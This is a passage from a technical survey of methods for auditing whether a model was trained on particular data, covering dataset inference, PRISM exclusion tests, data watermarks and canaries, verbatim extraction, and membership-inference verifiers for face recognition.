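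A weak signal in each text can become a strong one over many texts. Maini and colleagues used this in dataset inference, which tests whether a developer used a collection, such as all the chapters of an author's books. The claimant supplies the suspect texts and a second set of the same kind that the developer cannot have obtained. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The auditor divides each set into two parts, A and B.
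2. For every text in the A parts, the auditor computes 52 membership scores, including the loss, Min-K% and several comparisons with altered versions of the text.
3. A linear regression on the A parts finds the weighting of the scores that best separates suspect texts from held-out ones.
4. The auditor applies this weighting to the B parts and uses a *t*-test to check whether the suspect texts score more like members on average.

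The regression is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text. One score based on altered texts had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers but only 0.32 on medical abstracts.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 held-out texts from each of the Pile's 20 subsets. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had not used the texts. It was below 0.001 for 19 subsets and 0.01 for the other. When they compared two held-out sets with each other, no *p*-value was below 0.58, so there were no false positives at their threshold of 0.1.

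These results depend partly on how the researchers prepared the scores. They tried six ways of treating extreme values, and three produced at least one false positive. They recommend one that produced none, but they chose it using the same data. An auditor should make such choices before looking at the results.

Shetty and colleagues later tried dataset inference on a smaller Pythia model that they had trained further on known texts. At a *p*-value threshold of 0.05, the method detected two of the five collections they had used. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, it would have detected four. The fifth collection, medical abstracts, had a *p*-value of 0.78 even though the model had trained on it, so a developer could not use a high *p*-value to show that a collection was excluded from training.

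The hardest requirement to meet is a held-out set that is private and comes from the same distribution as the suspect texts, so that only training can explain a difference. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that a final version is usually more polished and complete than a draft, so a model may give it a lower loss without having trained on it.

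They also raise a deeper objection, which applies even to perfectly matched drafts: publishing a text influences what other people write. If J.K. Rowling had chosen between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne by a coin flip, a draft with the unused name would be perfectly matched to the published book. A model trained only on Wikipedia and similar sources, with every excerpt of the books removed, would still give the published version a lower loss, because the web has many articles about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. To correct for this, the auditor would have to simulate a world in which the other version was published, including every review and fan page, and retrain the model on text from that world.

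The effect could explain the whole difference for a bestseller. It is probably small for an obscure novel with few reviews, but an auditor cannot measure it directly. Removing character names and other widely quoted details from both versions would reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

### Calibrated *p*-values and lists of suspicious documents

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) proposed a more careful way to combine the evidence. The method tests single documents and whole collections, and lists the documents that the developer most likely used. The auditor needs token probabilities, a small set of documents whose membership in the training data is known, and two further sets of documents known to be outside it.

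The auditor splits each document into chunks and computes several membership scores for every chunk. A logistic regression on the documents with known membership gives the weights for combining these into one score. Comparing this score with those of chunks from the first set of non-members gives each chunk a *p*-value. If a document has *J* chunks with *p*-values *p*₁ to *p*ⱼ, its score is

*T* = (1/*J*) × Σ cot(π*p*ⱼ), summed over its chunks.

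The cotangent is very large for very small *p*-values and zero at 0.5, so a single revealing passage can dominate the score. If one chunk out of eight has a *p*-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the score is about 40, compared with zero if all eight had 0.5. A plain average of the eight *p*-values would be 0.44, too close to 0.5 to stand out. The cotangent score therefore suits long documents, where a model may have memorized only a few passages.

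The auditor then compares the document with *n* documents from the second set of non-members, called the calibration set:

document *p*-value = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

With 99 calibration documents, the smallest possible p-value for a single document is 0.01. To test a whole collection, the auditor measures how much the distribution of its scores differs from that of the calibration set, then shuffles the documents between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

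A list of suspicious documents needs a correction for multiple testing. If an auditor tests 1,000 documents that were not in the training data at a threshold of 0.05, the test will wrongly flag about 50. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of non-members on the list. To keep that share to 10% when testing *m* documents, the auditor sorts the *p*-values, finds the largest rank *r* at which the *r*-th smallest is at most 0.10 × *r*/*m*, and lists the first *r* documents. With 30 documents, the cutoff is 0.0033 if one document is listed and 0.033 if ten are. The calibration set must be large enough to produce *p*-values this small.

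Niu and colleagues tested the method on pretraining data (from a model's original training) and on fine-tuning data. In the last two columns below, each collection contains 30 to 100 documents, half of which are members. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Data and model (Niu and colleagues) | Members flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Collections flagged | Members listed |
|---|---|---|---|
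| Scientific papers, pretraining, Pythia-6.9B | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, fine-tuning for ten epochs, Pythia-2.8B | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning for two epochs, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

On the scientific papers, perplexity alone flagged 4.2% of members at the same false positive rate, so combining scores helped a lot. Even with combined scores, the method can show that a developer probably used part of a publisher's archive but identify very few of the papers. In these three experiments, non-members made up less than 10% of the lists, as intended.

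The guarantees do not resolve the objection raised by Zhang and colleagues. They hold for one fixed model, so the probability is taken over documents, not training runs, and a "bad" model for one novel would still give that novel a tiny *p*-value. The guarantees also require the non-members under test to be exchangeable with the calibration documents, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. This was a reasonable assumption in the experiments, because the researchers knew which documents the developer had used and drew the non-members from the same source. In a real audit, the auditor has to find such documents, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider usually cannot do.

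Niu and colleagues calculate that if the distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the error rates rise by at most δ. If δ is 0.2, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% could have a true rate of 25%. But an auditor cannot measure δ without knowing how the suspect documents would have scored had the developer not used them. Small mismatches can matter. In the medical experiment, a calibration set with too many long answers pushed the share of non-members on the list above 10% when members were rare.

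For real audits, the paper suggests using texts published after the model's release as non-members, but these would again be newer than the texts being tested. It lists shifts in time and subject as an open problem. The framework would be more convincing for a publisher that had chosen at random, before publication, which articles to withhold. Even then, only the published articles could have influenced other training data.

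### Showing that data were not used

All of these tests look for evidence that a dataset was used, so a high *p*-value from any of them does not show that it was excluded. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that rewording text before training also weakens such tests. A developer that wants to prove it left a dataset out needs a test that starts by assuming the dataset was used and can reject that assumption.

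Shetty and colleagues designed a test called PRISM, which relies on a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset. Two language models that have not trained on a set of documents tend to agree on which ones are hard to predict. If one of them then trains on the documents, its difficulty ranking changes, because its predictions improve most on the hardest documents.

To rank the documents, PRISM uses a refinement of Min-K%. For each token, the auditor computes

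*z* = (log *p*(token) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that the model could have produced at that point. A document's score is the average *z* of its lowest-scoring tokens. The auditor then computes the rank correlation ρ between the scores from two models, which is 1 if both put the documents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For Wikipedia articles, the correlation between a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and a larger reference model was 0.84. After Shetty and colleagues trained the smaller model on those articles, along with six billion tokens of other text, it fell to 0.25.

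In a real audit there is no earlier version to compare with, so the auditor cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.6 is high or low. PRISM supplies a second point of comparison. The auditor trains a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also pushing its token probabilities towards those of the audited model. This copy stands in for the audited model as it would be if the developer had used the dataset. The test statistic is

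Δ = ρ(reference, audited) − ρ(copy, audited).

A positive Δ means the audited model ranks the documents more like the reference model, which did not train on them, than like the copy, which did. The auditor recomputes Δ on 10,000 random resamples of the documents. If Δ is zero or negative in fewer than about 5% of the resamples, the auditor concludes that the developer did not use the dataset.

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets of 359 to 990 documents. For four Pythia models that had not trained on any of the datasets, PRISM correctly ruled out training on every one, with *p*-values of 0.0002 or less. For a model they had trained on all eight, no *p*-value was below 0.11, so PRISM never wrongly ruled out training. They also tested that model on documents from the same eight sources, held out of its training. PRISM ruled out training on seven of these sets and was inconclusive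 on the eighth. This is the most convincing result, because it shows that PRISM can separate used from unused documents of the same kind on a single model.

However, the outcome depends on the reference model. The table shows results on four datasets for reference models of different sizes. The audited models had 410 million parameters.

| Size of the reference model (Shetty and colleagues) | Untrained model correctly cleared | Trained model wrongly cleared |
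|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 160 million parameters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 billion parameters | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

If the reference model is too weak, PRISM clears a developer that did use the data, which is the worst error an exclusion test can make. The paper gives no rule for how strong the reference model must be. It also does not test a larger model trained on the datasets, so the error rate for commercial models is unknown. For the small model, PRISM produced no wrong clearances in eight trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. That figure assumes the trials were independent, although they all used the same model.

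The need for a reference model also limits which data an auditor can test. Shetty and colleagues suggest an open model whose training data predates the dataset. That works for a benchmark released this year but not for a novel from 2015, because no capable language model is that old. A customer would therefore struggle to use PRISM to prove that a supplier used no pirated books, unless the developer of another capable model can prove that its training data excluded those books. The test also assumes that the developer used either all of the dataset or none of it, and the results become less stable with fewer than about 150 documents. The auditor also needs the audited model's probabilities for every possible next token, which few commercial services provide.

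### Data used in reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models to solve problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer supplies a problem, the model generates several answers, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. The developer's data are the problems, which can be valuable and private or come from a benchmark meant only for testing.

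Tests based on loss work poorly on data used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the model trains on its own answers, which change during training, and has no fixed text to memorize. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the audited model with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. For each problem, the auditor generates eight answers from each model, then measures how much more often the audited model is right and how far its token probabilities have moved from those of the checkpoint. A classifier combines these measurements into one membership score.

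The auditor needs the earlier checkpoint or something very close to it, token probabilities from both models, and a program that can check the answers. In the main experiments, the researchers also gave the classifier problems of the same kind, labelled by whether they were in the training data. If the developer started from a published open model and released the result, an outsider may have everything except the labelled problems.

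Liu and colleagues trained two open Qwen models on competition mathematics, using two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. Their membership test had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.84, while none of the loss-based tests they tried exceeded 0.65. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test identified 7% to 15% of the problems used in training. But they evaluated it on only 508 problems, so a rate of 0.1% means there were no false positives in the sample, and the true false positive rate could be several times higher.

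The results varied greatly with how well the model could already solve a problem. GRPO computes an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward for this problem) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training on the problem changes the model. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes almost nothing to training and leaves hardly any trace, even though the developer used it.

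| Problems (Liu and colleagues) | AUC across models and algorithms |
|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after training | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Never solved, before or after training | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| All others | 0.77 to 0.94 |

Easy problems also cause false positives. Training on some problems makes a model better at similar ones, so its success rate can rise on a problem the developer never used.

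A classifier trained on models from one algorithm often did much worse on models from the other, so an auditor who does not know the developer's method should expect weaker results than these. The signal also grew during training, as performance on the training problems increasingly exceeded performance on new ones. A full run made 60 passes through the problems, so a developer that makes only a few will probably leave a weaker signal.

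Liu and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on the overall results. But in the GRPO experiments, the share of problems that the model always solved was 23% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger one. If a benchmark maintainer suspects that a developer trained a very capable model on the test questions, this test may not settle the matter, because the model may already have been able to answer most of them.

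## Marking data before release so that its use can be shown

Ordinary membership inference has no reliable false positive rate, because nobody can check how the same model would treat a novel if the developer had left it out. A data owner who plans ahead can get around this by adding something random to the data before publishing it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner defines a set *X* of possible marks, such as all nine-digit numbers, and draws one at random, giving each the same chance.
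2. She publishes the data with this mark and keeps the alternatives unpublished.
3. Once the developer has released a model, an auditor computes its loss on the mark and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. If the mark is among the *k* lowest, the auditor concludes that the developer trained the model on it.

A canary is a random string planted in data before release so that someone can later show a model was trained on that data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news article with a canary in the page's HTML code, where a crawler can collect it but readers don't see it.

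### The bound on false accusations

If the owner draws the mark uniformly from *X*, and independently of how the developer collects the other data and trains the model, then

false positive rate ≤ *k*/|*X*|,

where |*X*| is the number of possible marks. The proof by Zhang and colleagues is short. Take any model *f* that the developer trained without the mark. Its losses put the members of *X* in a fixed order, and at most *k* of them can hold the first *k* places. (If there are ties, the auditor gives each tied mark the worst of the places they share.) The owner's draw had nothing to do with *f*, so the chance that it picked one of those *k* marks is at most *k*/|*X*|. This is true of every *f*, so it is also true on average over all the models that training could have produced:

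Pr[rank ≤ *k*] = average over *f* of Pr[rank of *x* under *f* ≤ *k*] ≤ *k*/|*X*|.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a rank in the top 10 has a false positive rate of at most 10 in a billion, or 1 in 100 million. Computing a billion losses takes a lot of compute, but the auditor can compare the published number with a random sample of the alternatives instead. If it ranks first against 9,999 others, the false positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000, since each of the 10,000 numbers was equally likely to come first.

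The auditor never has to retrain the model. A model may by chance have an unusually low loss on a particular number, but this leads to a false accusation only if the owner happened to draw that number.

The bound fails if the owner chooses the mark after seeing the model's results. Suppose a novelist searches her published book for the phrase with the lowest loss and then presents it as her mark. Her choice depends on the model, so the draw is neither uniform nor independent. Reporting only the best of several properly drawn marks is a milder version of the same mistake. With 20 marks, each tested at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false hit is about 18%. An owner can address suspicion of either mistake by publishing a commitment to the mark, the set of alternatives and the planned test before the book comes out.

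Even if the mark was drawn properly, independence can also fail if other people repeat it, as they would a character's name. A hidden string probably won't spread this way, but some websites copy whole pages. A top rank therefore shows that the developer trained on the mark, but not which site it came from.

### How often a mark has to appear

The bound says nothing about missed detections, and a model that meets a mark once in training may keep no trace of it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, measured how much repetition a mark needs. A data watermark is a random change that the owner makes throughout a collection. They tried two kinds: adding the same random string to the end of every document, and replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. They measured the strength of a watermark as

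*Z* = (loss on the mark − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives' losses.

In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents lowered the loss on the mark, with little further gain beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because an average over more tokens varies less between alternative strings. Adding more unmarked training data weakened the watermark in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed it in one with 410 million. This is encouraging for audits of large models, although both of these models are tiny by commercial standards.

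To test at a larger scale, Wei and colleagues used BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data include many hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints of files that look like random strings. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times were reliably detectable at a 5% false positive rate. Length again affected detection. A 128-character hash with only 12 occurrences had a *Z* of about −10, while 32-character hashes gave strong signals only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes with many occurrences left weak traces because most of the repeats were in a single document. A newspaper that puts one string in a hundred articles can therefore expect a stronger trace than a novelist who repeats it on every page of one book.

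### A separate draw for every item

An owner can also put a new mark on each item and combine the evidence. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, have the owner make two slightly different versions of each picture or sentence and flip a coin to choose which one to publish. For a picture, one version adds a faint pattern and the other subtracts it, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The auditor then scores both versions with any membership test. If the developer did not use the data, the published version scores higher in about half of the pairs. With 100 pairs, it would score higher in 60 or more by chance only 2.8% of the time.

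Each query costs money, so the auditor tests pairs in random order and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each pair, the auditor updates a confidence interval for the number of wins in all *N* pairs, and reports a detection once the lower end reaches a threshold *T*. Checking an ordinary confidence interval again and again would produce too many false alarms. This one has a probability of at most α of ever missing the true number, however often the auditor looks. The other risk is that chance alone produces *T* wins. To keep the total false positive rate below *p*, the owner chooses *T* so that

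(*e*^*r* / (1 + *r*)^(1 + *r*))^(*N*/2) ≤ *p* − α, where *r* = 2*T*/*N* − 1.

With 5,000 pairs, *p* = 5% and α = 2.5%, *T* is about 2,640, so the auditor must be confident that the published version wins at least 53% of the pairs. An owner can reduce the false positive rate by setting *p* lower, which raises the threshold.

The table compares the coin-flip method with radioactive data, which Alexandre Sablayrolles and three colleagues introduced in 2020. With radioactive data, the owner adds a different pattern to each class of picture, and the auditor checks whether the weights in the model's last layer align with those patterns. The owner has to know in advance how the developer will label the pictures, and the auditor needs the weights. The coin-flip method was tested without that knowledge or the weights, using only the model's predicted labels.

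| Training data (Huang, Gong and Reiter) | Share marked | Detections with coin flips | Detections with radioactive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 1% | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The coin-flip method raised no false alarms in 20 trials on each dataset when the developer had used none of the marked pictures. To test it on text, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 sentences, 1,000 of which they had marked by publishing one of two paraphrases. The method detected the marked sentences' use in every trial after a single pass through the data. The researchers did not test pretraining, where marked text would be a far smaller share of the data.

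A novelist who doesn't want a program to paraphrase her sentences could write two versions of several hundred sentences herself and flip a coin to choose which version of each to publish. This would control the false positive rate just as well, provided that reviewers don't quote those sentences. Nobody knows whether a large model would retain enough from one copy of the book for her to detect that it was used in training.

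### Marks for small collections

Two versions give the auditor little information per item, which is a problem for small collections. *RepoMark* uses 100 versions and marks code by renaming local variables, which doesn't change what the program does. For each mark, a separate code model generates 100 names that are about equally predictable, and the owner publishes one at random. The auditor ranks the published name among the 100 by the audited model's loss, then adds up the ranks over all marks. If the developer did not use the code, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, so the expected average is 50.5. With 30 marks the expected sum is 1,515, and a sum below about 1,255 (an average rank of about 42) would occur by chance 5% of the time.

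The researchers trained three code models on collections in which they had marked 1% of the repositories (each the set of files for one project). On one model and dataset, the method identified 92% of the marked repositories at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54% for the two-version method using the same kind of renaming. It found 74% of marked repositories with ten files and all of those with 50 or more.

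The paper describes the changes as hard to notice because they affect fewer than four tokens per 100 lines. But in one of its examples, a variable that holds an inventory count changes from "inv" to "patch". The program still runs, but the new name could mislead a programmer reading the code, and the paper's automatic measures of code quality don't directly test for that.

*Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) presents MembershipTracker, a tool for people who own a tiny share of a large picture collection. The owner blends each picture with random colour stripes (70% picture, 30% stripes) and adds a little computer-generated noise, which makes the picture so unusual that a model trained on it memorizes it. The auditor then compares the model's average loss on the owner's pictures with its averages for simulated owners whose pictures the developer did not use.

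In the CIFAR-100 experiments, an ordinary loss test at a 1% false positive rate found 1.3% of unmarked training pictures. Adding the stripes raised this to 16%, and the noise raised it to 58%. Averaging over each owner's 25 pictures, which made up 0.1% of the training set, identified every owner. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million pictures and 1,000 owners, the method identified every owner with no false positives when each had marked 63 pictures, about 0.005% of the training set. With 32 pictures each, it identified just over 75% of owners at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

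These false positive rates are measured, with no guarantee from a random draw. "No false positives" means the test flagged none of the typically 5,000 simulated owners. Even if those owners were independent, the true rate could be about 0.06%. The simulated owners also have different photographs from the real owner's, so the comparison could be unfair to the developer. An owner could fix this by putting other random stripes on her own pictures and ranking the published stripes among them. The *k*/|*X*| bound would then apply.

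Greg Peverill-Conti's 700 photographs made up about 0.07% of IBM's collection, a large enough share for detection, going by these results. But he would have had to put visible stripes on his portraits before posting them. The test also uses an image classifier's loss, while a deployed face recognition model returns only embeddings.

### Marks that show in generated text

Most tests for marks in text need token probabilities, which many services do not provide. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a mark that an auditor can detect from generated text alone. The dataset's owner secretly draws 250 pairs of fairly common words, and a language model edits the dataset so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. The auditor then asks the audited model for 20,000 texts and counts how many of the secret pairs occur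 unusually often compared with all the pairs the owner could have drawn.

If 1% of all possible pairs pass this test, about 2.5 of the 250 secret pairs should pass by chance, and the probability that eight or more pass is about 0.4%. As with the rank bound, the false positive rate follows from the owner's random draw, regardless of how the model was designed or trained.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on marked questions from three benchmarks and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% threshold. An earlier watermark was detected from generated text in only 10 of 60 runs. That method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and rewrites the data to favour the green ones. Both tests fine-tuned models on a small dataset for three passes, so the results may not carry over to a novel among trillions of tokens of pretraining data. They are more relevant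 to a benchmark maintainer worried about fine-tuning on the test questions.

### Removing or weakening the marks

A developer can remove a mark without knowing it is there. Many developers clean web pages and remove repeated passages before training, which can strip out hidden text and most copies of a repeated string. Repeating a canary makes a model more likely to memorize it, but also makes it easy to find. Readers can't tell lookalike letters from ordinary ones, but a developer can convert them back, and they interfere with text search until that happens. Marks that differ for each item are more likely to survive, because no string repeats across the collection.

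Deliberate attempts to evade detection often make the model worse. Adding noise during training cut the coin-flip method's detections on CIFAR-100 from 20 of 20 to 2 of 20 when the auditor had the least information, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 74% to 64%. *RepoMark* still detected 66% to 71% of the marked repositories after a developer renamed every suitable variable, and the resulting model solved fewer programming problems.

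Chen and Pattabiraman found that a developer can make marks harder to detect by training the finished model further on unmarked pictures. In a test with 25 owners who had marked their pictures, further training on 20,000 unmarked pictures made the model slightly more accurate. A threshold low enough to detect every owner's mark would then have wrongly flagged 43% of the simulated non-members. A developer with plenty of unmarked data might do this routinely, so failing to detect a mark does not support a claim that the data was excluded from training.

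### Random strings already in published data

Data that is already public can no longer be marked before release, but some of it already contains random strings that can serve as canaries. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses in this way. Because the formats of these strings are known, an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed.

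For each identifier in the suspect data, the auditor generates 127 alternatives, combines several membership scores into one, and ranks the real identifier among the 128. If the developer did not use the data, the ranks should be spread evenly. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one. With 100 identifiers, finding 67 in the top half instead of the expected 50 would give a *p*-value below 0.01.

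Rossi and colleagues tested three Pythia models and OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. With 100 identifiers from each collection, all 31 tests on training data gave *p*-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on data outside the training sets gave *p*-values of 0.066 or more, so none was a false positive at the 0.01 threshold.

The alternatives must match the real format exactly. When the researchers generated strings that differed from it, for example in capitalization, the test produced false positives. The auditor also has to check whether an identifier appears elsewhere. The hash of an empty file, for instance, appears in code and error messages across the web, so a model may have a low loss on it without having trained on the suspect data.

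The method suits code and technical forums, but most novels and photographs contain no such strings. Rossi and colleagues extended it to a set of school mathematics problems by replacing the numbers in each problem with others that also work. After they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 100 of these problems, testing only 50 of them was enough to detect the training. The guarantee is weaker for these problems because people tend to write them with convenient numbers, which a model may predict more easily even if it has never trained on the problem.

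### Verbatim extraction

An owner with no marks and no natural identifiers may still be able to get the model to reproduce the text. This is the evidence that The New York Times used against OpenAI, and it requires only text outputs. Zhang and colleagues treat it as another ranking test, in which the real passage competes with everything else the model could plausibly have written. If all the plausible outputs are about equally likely, then roughly

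false positive rate ≤ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs.

Suppose the model reproduces 50 tokens of a novel, and each token had two equally plausible choices. There are then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, so even after a million prompts the probability of a match by chance is at most about one in a billion. The auditor has to count every attempt, including failed prompts and repeated samples from the same prompt.

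Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, so in practice the condition is that the model could not plausibly have produced the passage without training on it. The passage should be long and hard to predict, and the prompt should be short and reveal little of it. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", repeats a string from the prompt, or gives a standard answer to a common question does not show that it was trained on a particular text.

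A plot summary is much weaker evidence than a reproduced passage, because a model can learn the plot from reviews or an encyclopedia article. A famous passage may also come from a page that quotes it. The auditor should therefore choose passages that a web search finds only in the book itself, though a model is least likely to have memorized these. As Wei and colleagues point out, models cannot reproduce most of their training texts exactly, so the novelist can learn almost nothing from a failed extraction.

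## Training a verifier after the model is finished

An owner of unmarked data has a better chance of verifying that a model was trained on it if the developer cooperates with a Membership Inference Test (MINT). DeAlcala and colleagues use the term Passive MINT for tests in which the auditor trains the verifier after the developer has finished the model. They first tried this approach on face recognition.

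### The procedure

1. The auditor obtains the audited model, or sends records to the developer and gets back the activations.
2. The developer supplies a labelled sample of members.
3. The auditor assembles external data, meaning non-members of the same kind.
4. The auditor runs both groups through the audited model and stores the activations, the final output or both.
5. The auditor trains the verifier to tell the two groups apart.
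6. The auditor measures the verifier's errors on members and non-members kept out of its training, and then applies it to the disputed record.

For each record the verifier outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1. Training reduces

loss = −log *p* for a member, or −log(1 − *p*) for a non-member,

which moves *p* towards 1 for members and towards 0 for non-members. The audited model's own weights stay fixed.

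The verifier needs examples correctly labelled as members or non-members of the model's training set. Face databases share many pictures, so a supposed non-member may be in the training set under another file name. DeAlcala and colleagues checked their external data for such overlaps. The developer could also pick an unrepresentative sample of members, so it would be safer for the auditor to draw the sample at random from a list the developer has already committed to.

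Passive MINT works directly on the audited model, so the auditor doesn't need to know how to copy the model or pay for shadow models. This matters most for activations, because internal channels play different roles in separately trained networks. A pattern in channel 17 of a shadow model is therefore weak evidence about channel 17 of the audited model. However, Passive MINT needs a labelled sample, which a shadow-model test can do without.

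### Two designs for the verifier

Face recognition models are usually convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers called activations that shows where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 64 channels of 56 × 56 activations produces 200,704 activations for one photograph. At four bytes each, they take up about 0.8 megabytes per photograph, or 80 gigabytes for 100,000 photographs.

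DeAlcala and colleagues tried two verifiers. One is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. It receives only the largest activation in each channel, which reduces the input from 200,704 numbers to 64. They used maximums because earlier work suggested that training data produce unusually high activations, and averages worked less well. The perceptron can also take the model's final output, the embedding.

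The other verifier is a small convolutional network that receives the full grids, so it can also use where in the picture the activations are high. It needs much more data per record. A version with a third of the parameters was 7 or 8 points less accurate, but versions with three or ten times as many were no more accurate, and neither were two standard image networks with millions of parameters.

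### The face recognition study

The audited models were three published ResNet-100 face recognition networks. One was trained on MS1Mv3, which has 5.2 million pictures of 91,000 people, and the other two on Glint360K, which has 17 million pictures of 360,000 people. The non-members came from four other collections. Three (IJB-C, FDDB and the computer-generated GANDiffFace) were used to train the verifier, and the fourth, Adience, supplied the 26,500 non-members for the test. The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 0.50.

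| Accuracy of the verifier (DeAlcala and colleagues) | MS1Mv3 model | First Glint360K model | Second Glint360K model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, final output only | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Perceptron, four layers | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional, layer nearest the input | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Convolutional, layer nearest the output | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Convolutional, four layers | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

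Most of these verifiers were trained on 50,000 members and 50,000 non-members. The members made up about 1% of MS1Mv3 or 0.3% of Glint360K. With only 500 of each, the convolutional verifier on the earliest layer still reached 0.73 on the MS1Mv3 model and 0.87 on both Glint360K models. If that held in real audits, a developer could give the auditor just 500 training photographs.

The earliest layer also gave the convolutional verifier its best single-layer results. One reason may be that early layers keep fine detail from the picture, while later ones discard whatever doesn't help identify the person. But that detail includes sharpness, compression and lighting, which depend on where the picture came from, whether or not the model trained on it.

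### Learning the database instead of the training set

All the members in this study came from one database and all the non-members from others, so the verifier could have learned to tell the databases apart instead of detecting membership. To reduce this risk, DeAlcala and colleagues found, cropped and aligned every face with the same software, resized it to 112 × 112 pixels, and kept the people in the verifier's training separate from those in the test. They also repeated the test with other databases in place of Adience, and accuracy with all four layers stayed between 0.78 and 0.90.

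Testing on Adience shows that the verifier can handle non-members from a new database, but the members in the test came from the same database as the members it had learned from. A verifier that had learned only what MS1Mv3 pictures look like would therefore pass the test, because it would call the Adience pictures non-members. Checking for this would require unused pictures from the same source, and there was no obvious supply because the developers had trained on the databases as published.

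An experiment in the paper's appendix points to the same problem. DeAlcala and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, took non-members from other image collections, and gave the verifier an early layer. The verifier reached 0.94 to 0.99 on seven network designs. They then changed the resolution of the CIFAR-100 images before training one of them, a ResNet-50.

| Width and height in pixels (DeAlcala and colleagues) | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
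|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verifier | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

They interpret this as confirmation that membership is harder to detect at low resolution, but blur is a simpler explanation. CIFAR-100 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 64 adds blur but no detail. The other collections have pictures at least 64 pixels wide, which remain sharp at that size. If the non-members were resized the same way, the verifier could have reached 0.94 by separating blurred pictures from sharp ones. At 32 pixels and below, where no pictures need enlarging, most of its success disappears.

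In *Membership Inference Test*, Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier with six convolutional layers on 64% of each dataset and used the other 36% as non-members, so members and non-members came from the same dataset. They also trained a separate verifier for each class, so one verifier, for example, compared only images of cats. On CIFAR-10, the six convolutional layers gave AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52, which is chance level, and the last two layers, just before the classifier's answer, gave 0.72 and 0.66. On CIFAR-100, the first layer gave 0.50 and the last two gave 0.83 and 0.85. The late layers therefore carried nearly all the information about membership, whereas the early layers had worked best when members and non-members came from different databases.

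### Accuracy on halves of one dataset

The group's 2025 paper on joint training contains another fair comparison. DeAlcala and colleagues mainly studied a verifier trained together with the audited model, but they also trained one afterwards, which did much worse. They split each dataset's training pictures in half, trained the audited model on one half and used the other as external data. They tested six network designs on each dataset. The datasets included GTSRB (German traffic signs), Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and CASIA WebFace (500,000 pictures of 10,575 people).

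| Dataset (DeAlcala and colleagues) | Accuracy of a verifier trained after the fact |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
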